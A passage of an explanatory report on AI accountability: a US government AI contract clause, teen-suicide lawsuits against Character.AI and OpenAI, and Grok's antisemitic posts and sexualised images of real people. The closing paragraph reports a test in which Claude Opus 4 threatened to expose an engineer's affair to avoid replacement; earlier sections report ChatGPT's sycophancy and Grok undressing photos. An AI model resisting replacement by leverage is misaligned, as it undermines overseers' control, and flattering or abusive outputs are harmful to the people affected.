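The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, wrote a standard contract clause on AI. Its early 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), closely repeated the order's language. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a revised version that summer, including the "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes what changed.

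| | GSA draft, early 2026 | Final clause, effective 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | The system must be truthful and put "historical accuracy" first | The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" towards "accuracy" |
| Ideology | The system must be neutral, with "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" named as a dogma | Ban on partisan or ideological judgements removed |
| Government tests | May cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" | The same |
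| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system | The contractor pays if it broke the principles | The contractor's share is capped at 25 per cent of the order's value |

Even the word "historical", the clearest reference to the Gemini images, has been removed from the passage on accuracy. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes with "Hallelujah" and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Others were more cautious. The clause still lets the government ask for documents about the principles and test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term it does not explain. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose answers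 they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political use than the earlier drafts.

The Defense Department has kept more of the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo telling the department's buyers that they must comply with the order and the OMB guidance. The memo came with model contract language on both principles, which each part of the department may adapt to the purchase and its risks. A supplier could therefore face the ideological test in one federal contract and only the milder GSA wording in another.

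These rules have outlasted the coverage, much as Downs would have predicted for programmes created while attention was high. The OMB guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. The GSA clause remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal regulation, which has no date yet. The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A separate image generator sold to an agency could therefore still produce racially mixed Nazi soldiers without its supplier breaching the clause.

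## Teenagers, suicide and the changes at Character.AI and ChatGPT

Since October 2024, parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots. Reporters, legislators and regulators took up the cases, and both companies added protections for minors. News stories, lawsuits and official demands often came within days of one another.

### Two families sue

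Character.AI lets people talk with "Characters", chatbots, mostly made by other users, that may play a celebrity, a video-game hero or a romantic partner. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Investors valued it at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, before it had any revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In 2024 both founders and dozens of employees went back to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

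Weeks later Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide as a result of long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. The New York Times reported his story as the suit became public. Around the same time Character.AI published its safety measures. It had recently added a pop-up that directed users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. It also promised a notice after an hour of use, a clearer reminder that its chatbots are not real people, and changes to the model that minors used.

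Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. Within days the company announced a separate model for under-18s and promised tools for parents. It released these in March 2025 as a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which Characters, but not what they had talked about.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. The New York Times published a long account the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its products were responsible. In its answer to the suit, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

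Both figures may be right. If so, OpenAI had working software for detecting danger and a chatbot that gave the standard advice, but the conversations still went on for months.

### Timeline

| Date | Reporting, courts and officials | Company measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI lists new safety measures, including a crisis pop-up |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s |
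| March 2025 | | Character.AI starts weekly emails to parents |
| April and May 2025 | Users post examples of ChatGPT's flattery; a judge lets most of Garcia's case go ahead | OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o and changes its pre-release testing |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes plans for users in crisis |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies; Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
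| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI reports on retraining; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle with families; Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI begins using age prediction |
| February 2026 | A San Francisco court groups 12 cases against OpenAI | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
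| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits, informed parents and made money from users' attention. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies send their answers to the agency, not the public, so the inquiry could prompt a company to test more carefully without letting parents see the results.

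Five days later, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction the same day. The timing suggests that the company wanted an answer ready for the hearing, but its engineers must have started work on the system before then.

### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raine family sued. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off features such as voice and memory. Linking also tightens the limits on graphic content and romantic role-play. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI alerts them if its reviewers see signs that the teenager is in acute distress.

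Any parent or reporter could see and try these controls. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Teenagers can also decline to link their accounts or end the link later, though the parent is notified if they end it. OpenAI launched the controls without evidence that they reduce harm.

The larger weakness of parental controls is that a parent has to be worried enough to set them up. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, told reporters that the family had never been concerned about ChatGPT. "We felt that our son is totally safe," he said, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Mathias had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023.

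### Age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing age prediction, which does not depend on parents. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they gave and how they use the account, such as the times of day they are active. If it classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT applies the stricter rules. Misclassified adults can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

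OpenAI's age-prediction software is much harder for outsiders to check than parental controls. A reporter can open a new account and pretend to be 14, but the software relies partly on patterns of use that build up over time, so a quick test shows little. The most important figure is the share of teenagers whom the software treats as adults, and only OpenAI has the data to estimate it. The company announced the rollout without giving an error rate.

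### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI made the most drastic change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November and limit their time until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Such conversations were central to its product, although its chief executive said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

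Character.AI's earlier measures had not worked well. In September 2025, nine months after the company announced a separate model for teenagers, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative reported on 50 hours of conversations between its chatbots and adults using accounts registered to children. The two advocacy groups counted 669 harmful exchanges, about one every five minutes. They campaign for stricter rules and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, but the rate is too high for differences of judgement to explain all of it.

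Ending the conversations is a more convincing remedy than another filter, because it removes the setting in which families say the harm occurred. Microsoft used the same logic when it capped Bing's conversations at five turns. The ban's effectiveness depends on how well Character.AI can identify users under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages. Garcia wanted proof that Character.AI could do so effectively, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* (2025).

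In a complaint against the company, Kentucky's attorney general objected that the ban covered only open-ended chat. Users under 18 could still use Stories, a new feature in which they choose a scenario for chatbots to act out, and the state alleges that some of the results were explicit and romantic. Headlines that Character.AI had banned teenagers from its chatbots therefore somewhat overstated the change.

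Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked the announcement to lawsuits and regulators, and Fortune noted that the ban might also protect the company from further legal action. News coverage had been heavy a year earlier, when Character.AI responded with pop-ups and reminders. By October 2025 it also faced several lawsuits and questions from the FTC, and a judge had let most of Garcia's case proceed. The legal risk had grown much more than the publicity, and the company made a larger concession.

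### Crisis referrals

A crisis referral is a message that directs a user to professional help, such as the American suicide and crisis line, 988. It is the easiest protection to add and to check, since a reporter can type a worrying sentence and see whether the message appears. Character.AI's pop-up was a crisis referral, and ChatGPT already gave them when Adam Raine used it.

His case shows why the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. If OpenAI's figure is right, he received more than 100. A person who has dismissed the same message many times may stop reading it, and a chatbot can follow it with a harmful reply.

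California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators to publish a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could rise because a chatbot got better at noticing distress, because more users were distressed, or because the software became oversensitive. The law also lets people sue an operator that breaks it, which may influence companies more than the reports do. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors.

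### Retraining ChatGPT

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its training. Fixing that requires changing how the model replies, which parental controls and pop-ups don't do.

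OpenAI did so with the help of more than 170 mental-health professionals. On 27 October 2025 it published results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which compared the new default version of GPT-5 with the August version and with the older GPT-4o. The table's middle columns give the share of replies in difficult test conversations that met OpenAI's standard. For the last column, clinicians rated replies from the new model and GPT-4o.

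| Topic | Share of weekly users | Replies meeting the standard, August GPT-5 | Replies meeting the standard, October GPT-5 | Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even 0.15 per cent of them is more than a million people. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimates of harmful or inadequate replies across all American chatbots largely on these figures.

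This is better evidence of a substantive fix than either company offered for its controls on minors, because it covers adults as well and includes a measurement from before the change. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and ran the automated grading. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the replies they rated, so what counts as a good reply can be uncertain. The tests also could not show whether people in distress did better afterwards.

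The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and to the August version of GPT-5. Its report, *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), classed 43 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 53 per cent of GPT-5's as harmful. OpenAI objected that the group had used the version for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had tested it before the October improvements. Both points are fair, and the test did not cover the retrained model, but the results undermine the assumption that newer models are safer.

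Readers of ordinary news would hardly have noticed the retraining, because outsiders could not see it happen or capture it in a screenshot. Reporters could test its effects by repeating conversations that had gone wrong, but they would need many long conversations to tell a real improvement from luck.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had dealt with a related fault before the Raine suit. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT very sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. Users posted replies in which it praised absurd business ideas or supported someone's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

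That visible fix immediately corrected the fault people were complaining about. OpenAI then explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model learns from signals that score its replies. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

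OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when its metrics were good. It also said it would give more weight to testers who talk to the model, let some users try versions early, and test for sycophancy before release. Outsiders could not observe these changes, but they could see one result in August, when the system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy test. OpenAI reported that the new default model scored almost three times better than the latest GPT-4o, and that sycophantic replies in real conversations had fallen by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones.

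The public embarrassment led to a quick reversal of the flattering update and then to a new measurement. The reversal did less for safety than it seemed to, because it returned users to the previous GPT-4o, which many of the lawsuits concern. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o itself too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

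Users also put pressure on OpenAI in the opposite direction. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, paying customers complained that they missed the older model, and OpenAI brought it back for them within days. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI was more likely to hear from people who had enjoyed the model's warmth than from those it might have harmed.

### The courts and the states in 2026

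In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Lawyers for the families and for Character.AI declined to comment to Fortune.

Her case still affected the law. The judge had treated the chatbot as a product, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), while OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas a service provider is generally liable only if it was careless. If the families convince the court that ChatGPT is a product, its design becomes the main issue, and extra warnings or controls would be a weaker defence.

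That question was still unsettled in December 2026. In February the San Francisco court grouped 12 cases, including the Raines', and in August it approved a team of lawyers to lead them, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By 1 December there were 33 cases.

The Habib family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor to their 15-year-old son, Mathias, after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it introduced dark ideas unprompted, according to The San Francisco Focal. The words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions, his father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). The family says that Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, and that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone. By then, OpenAI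 had introduced parental controls, retrained its models and started using age prediction. If the allegations are accurate, either its software failed to identify Mathias as a minor, or it did identify him and the protections for minors failed. The conversations also began with ancient philosophy, which a filter looking for signs of crisis could easily miss.

State governments have made the companies' safety measures part of their accusations. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They describe the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade and say some guardrails are easy to circumvent. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion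 to make people dependent on the chatbot. These are allegations, but they create a new risk for any company that adopts a visible fix. If it advertises a protection that works badly, the advertisement may become evidence against it.

Google now faces a similar suit over its chatbot, Gemini. In November 2026 a family alleged that Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan to kill herself, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

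Character.AI may close before it is clear whether its ban will last. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and said it would close the service if no suitable buyer appeared. A court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company told users what would happen to their subscriptions and data, but not whether a buyer would have to keep the restrictions on minors. In its court filings, it blamed legal costs in part but said the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

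### Did the pressure help the people most at risk?

On a favourable reading, publicity forced the companies to adopt protections they had put off. ChatGPT was open to users aged 13 and over for almost three years without parental controls. OpenAI launched them within five weeks of the Raine suit, so they were evidently not hard to build. Character.AI likewise had no separate model for minors until families sued.

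It is less clear that news coverage caused these changes. The Raines had asked the court to order age checks and parental controls, and OpenAI then introduced both, so the lawsuit explains these measures at least as well as the coverage does. But the lawsuits and the coverage were closely connected, since reporters took much of their detail from the families' court papers, and their stories made legislators and other parents aware of the cases. The companies also had good reason to protect children first, because stories about children move public opinion more than most other stories about AI.

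The less favourable reading is that the focus on teenagers drew effort away from adults. In five wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, the people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Six of the seven suits filed in November 2025 were on behalf of adults. A month later, the heirs of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). Parental controls and age checks are meant for minors and could not have protected the adults.

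This criticism fits Character.AI better than OpenAI. Character.AI's ban left open-ended conversations unchanged for adults, while OpenAI's retraining applied to all users. OpenAI's largest reported improvement was in handling psychosis and mania, which reporters had mostly described in adults. There is also no evidence that engineers working on age prediction would otherwise have improved the model's replies to people in distress.

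Age checks can, however, affect adults indirectly by giving a company a reason to loosen the rules for anyone who passes. On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He said it had mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases, and that verified adults would get more freedom, including access to erotica, as age checks expanded. Test results that OpenAI published 13 days later showed that its newest model still fell short of the company's own standard in about one in eleven replies in the hardest conversations about suicide.

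## Grok's antisemitic posts and its sexualised images of real people

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their chatbots after families described private conversations. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, tends to fail in public, because users of Musk's social network X can call on it by naming it in a post, and anyone can read the reply. Grok caused several scandals between February 2025 and January 2026, so we can check whether the promises xAI made after one scandal helped in the next.

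### "White genocide" and the promise to publish

In February 2025, X users discovered that xAI had changed Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, according to PolitiFact. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about killings of white farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a user who asked about a picture of a dog and received a long reply about the conspiracy theory. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern the same day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. A day later Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

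The Decoder blamed Musk's politics, since he had often promoted the same claims about South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that the company did not say what had happened to the staff responsible. xAI had now blamed an employee for a change to the prompt twice in three months, so whatever it did after February had not stopped staff from making such changes alone.

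On 16 May xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to review changes more strictly and to set up a team to watch Grok's replies around the clock, but outsiders could not see either of these measures.

### The "MechaHitler" posts

Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Its published prompt now included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that day, and Musk said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

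xAI apologised on 12 July for what it called "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives its explanation: late on 7 July, an update to code that feeds Grok had accidentally restored old instructions. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, Grok therefore repeated whatever views it found in a conversation, including hateful ones. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt.

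The July update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off, although xAI had promised in May that a team would monitor it day and night. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping even one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time staff. The monitoring team may have been separate from the safety team, but xAI has given no evidence that the monitoring worked.

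xAI also said that the faulty update was independent of the language model underneath Grok. Musk suggested otherwise on the day of the apology. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his post saying that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts could be true if the old instructions triggered the posts and the model's training made them possible. The programmer Ian Bicking made a similar argument, which Willison quotes: a small change to the prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's model must have had weaker protection to begin with. In that case the repair removed the trigger and left the weakness in place until xAI trained a new model.

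The company released its next model, Grok 4, within two days of the posts and without a system card. It lost a planned partnership with the American government over the scandal, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, though Hickok found federal agencies still using Grok in March 2026. Turkey banned the chatbot the week of the posts, but for insulting its president.

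### What the published prompt let outsiders check

xAI deserves credit for publishing something that some larger competitors kept secret. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of its system prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their main models.

Because xAI had published Grok's instructions, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI could tell Fortune (2025) on the day of the antisemitic posts exactly which ones the company had changed. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt to recreate how it would have answered at different dates, a test outsiders cannot run on a chatbot whose past instructions are secret. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the answers had moved to the right.

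Outsiders could also see some repairs. In mid-July users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI then added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Anyone could read the new line and ask Grok the same questions again.

But the instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts were not in the prompts it had published. Before xAI apologised, Willison had suspected the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness, and he corrected himself when xAI named different ones. Outsiders could not check xAI's new explanation because they had never seen the old code. xAI updated the public copy of its prompts by hand, which Willison called "clearly not adequate", and he recommended automatic publication.

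Other influences on Grok do not appear in its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views although its prompt did not tell it to. Earlier, in April, Grok had stopped repeating its criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, while xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Training or a filter could explain the change. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to disclose those controls too.

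xAI seems to have become less consistent about publishing Grok's prompts as attention faded. When the GitHub collection was about a year old, the tracking site SourcePulse listed its last change as six months earlier. Because Grok changes so often, it is more likely that the public copy fell out of date than that xAI left its prompts unchanged for half a year.

### Sexualised images on X

The worst Grok scandal involved pictures, and the published chat instructions revealed little about those. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. People replied to women's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the result publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

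404 Media had warned of this in May 2025, the month of the "white genocide" replies, when it reported in a headline that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites the story. The practice still either continued or returned on a far larger scale.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or 65 per cent of the posts it analysed. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 per cent of the posts. The Center's figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, so neither total is a count of victims.

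Later accounts dropped the uncertainty. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an automatically written entry in its incident monitor, presents the estimates of three million and 23,000 as fact. But even the lower estimate is very large, and the harm to individuals does not depend on the total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that one user had Grok turn a child's selfie, taken before school, into a picture of her in a bikini. The image was still on X on 15 January, as were 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample.

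Most coverage described a company whose product undressed women and children, while X described crime by users. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This view has some merit, because people do not usually blame the maker of photo-editing software for what a customer does with it. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people also put most of the blame on a user who ordered an AI to commit a crime. But Grok made the pictures itself and published them from its own account, and xAI could have made it refuse. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that sexualising children also broke xAI's own rules for users.

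### A paywall, then technical limits

Late on 8 January 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The change was easy to see, because non-subscribers who asked for a picture got a link to the subscription page. It made abusers easier to identify, since X had subscribers' names and payment details, but anyone who paid could still abuse the tool. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, quoted by SpaceDaily, said that X had merely turned a tool for producing illegal pictures into "a premium service".

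Within a day, The Verge found that any X user could get around the paywall and use Grok's editing tools for free, according to Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026). Non-subscribers could also use Grok's separate app and website.

On 14 January X announced technical limits on editing photographs of real people to undress them, and said it would block such images in places where they are illegal. These measures addressed the fault more directly than the paywall did, because they restricted what Grok would make rather than who could ask. However, a regional block does not protect a British woman when the person altering her photograph lives in a country without such a law.

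Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 3 February 2026) reported that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised images in the same numbers. But the chatbot still sexualised photographs in some cases, even after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent. In some prompts, the reporters said that the person pictured was a victim of abuse. A test with a few reporters' prompts cannot show how often this happened to ordinary users, but it does show that the January limits worked better where the public and journalists could see the results than in private chats.

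### What officials did

| Date | Officials | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | France calls the images illegal and refers them under EU law | |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X to explain | |
| 8 January | | X puts image generation in Grok's replies behind a paywall |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | X limits the editing of real people's photographs |
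| February and March | Ofcom tests X and Grok with its own accounts | |
| 15 May | Ofcom accepts X's commitments on hate and terrorist content | X agrees to review reported posts faster |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content and complaints | X has fixed a fault in its age checks |
| Early December | An EU ban on "nudification" tools takes effect | |

Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and the OECD's entry says that some countries later lifted their bans because of safety measures. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent further abuse, and California's ordered the company to stop, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The federal government did little at first, and Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on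 19 January that the tool was still operating in the country with limited intervention.

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain. After 11 months it has not used either power over Grok. Before fining X, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company reply. As of October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) recorded no such notice and gave no results from the tests with Ofcom's own accounts.

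The investigation led to one confirmed fix. Ofcom found that accounts without proof of age could still see some pornography, and X corrected this immediately. But Ofcom said the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. X's commitments on hate and terrorist content likewise cover what users post, not what Grok generates. They are easier to check than most AI companies' promises because X reports its performance every quarter, and it met its first targets for speed. Ofcom remained concerned about how X handles such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

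The law also limits what Ofcom can investigate. On 3 February it determined that xAI, unlike X, was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so it could investigate the pictures that Grok posted on X but not xAI's separate chatbot. Reporters had found that the first restriction did not apply to the separate app and website.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok, because Grok was either part of X or closely enough related to it. The European Commission was still investigating on 3 December 2026.

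The new ban on nudification tools took effect in the same week. Deepfakes tend to draw calls for legislation because their makers are hard to find, but in this case the company was known and a law already existed. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing that law. But the ban applies to the tool itself, while the existing law covers the tool only through the platform that offers it.

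X disputes much of this regulation. It is one of three companies whose lawyers were in court against Ofcom in October, and Musk is trying to overturn a €120 million fine that the EU imposed in December 2025 over transparency, not Grok. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had accepted X's proposals for correcting the violations. In September the American government joined the challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. X can comply with a regulator while contesting its right to punish, and doing so is an ordinary legal position, not proof of bad faith.

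### Press coverage alone and coverage with regulators

xAI responded to the 2025 posts mainly because of press and public pressure. Within days it gave an explanation and changed Grok's prompt. Its most lasting measure was publishing prompts, which helped reporters study Grok's political answers but did not prevent the next scandal. Review and monitoring might have prevented it, but the public could not see these measures and nobody outside the company checked them.

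In January 2026 officials became involved almost at once, so the effects of coverage are hard to separate from those of regulation. X made a small concession three days after Ofcom first wrote to it and a larger one two days after the formal investigation began. Continued reporting that the paywall did not work could also explain the larger concession, but the sequence resembles that at Character.AI, which made larger concessions as its legal risk grew.

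Regulators could also demand information that reporters could not get. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done "with nudification" before the investigation, and named X as a company that "has changed" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He gave no measurements, and a regulator has an interest in showing that its work succeeds. The Reuters test, though done without a regulator's powers and ten months old, remains better public evidence about Grok's pictures.

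Both kinds of pressure depend on a scandal harming the company. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report from March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. If they are right, heavy coverage gave the company a reason to leave the feature running, and only a fine, a block or a lawsuit would have countered that incentive.

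## Claude's blackmail test in 2025

Anthropic's own testers found Claude Opus 4's failure and the company published it, whereas members of the public discovered Grok's failures on a social network. The system card released with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 described a test in which the model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Nobody was harmed. News outlets were reporting the blackmail within a day.

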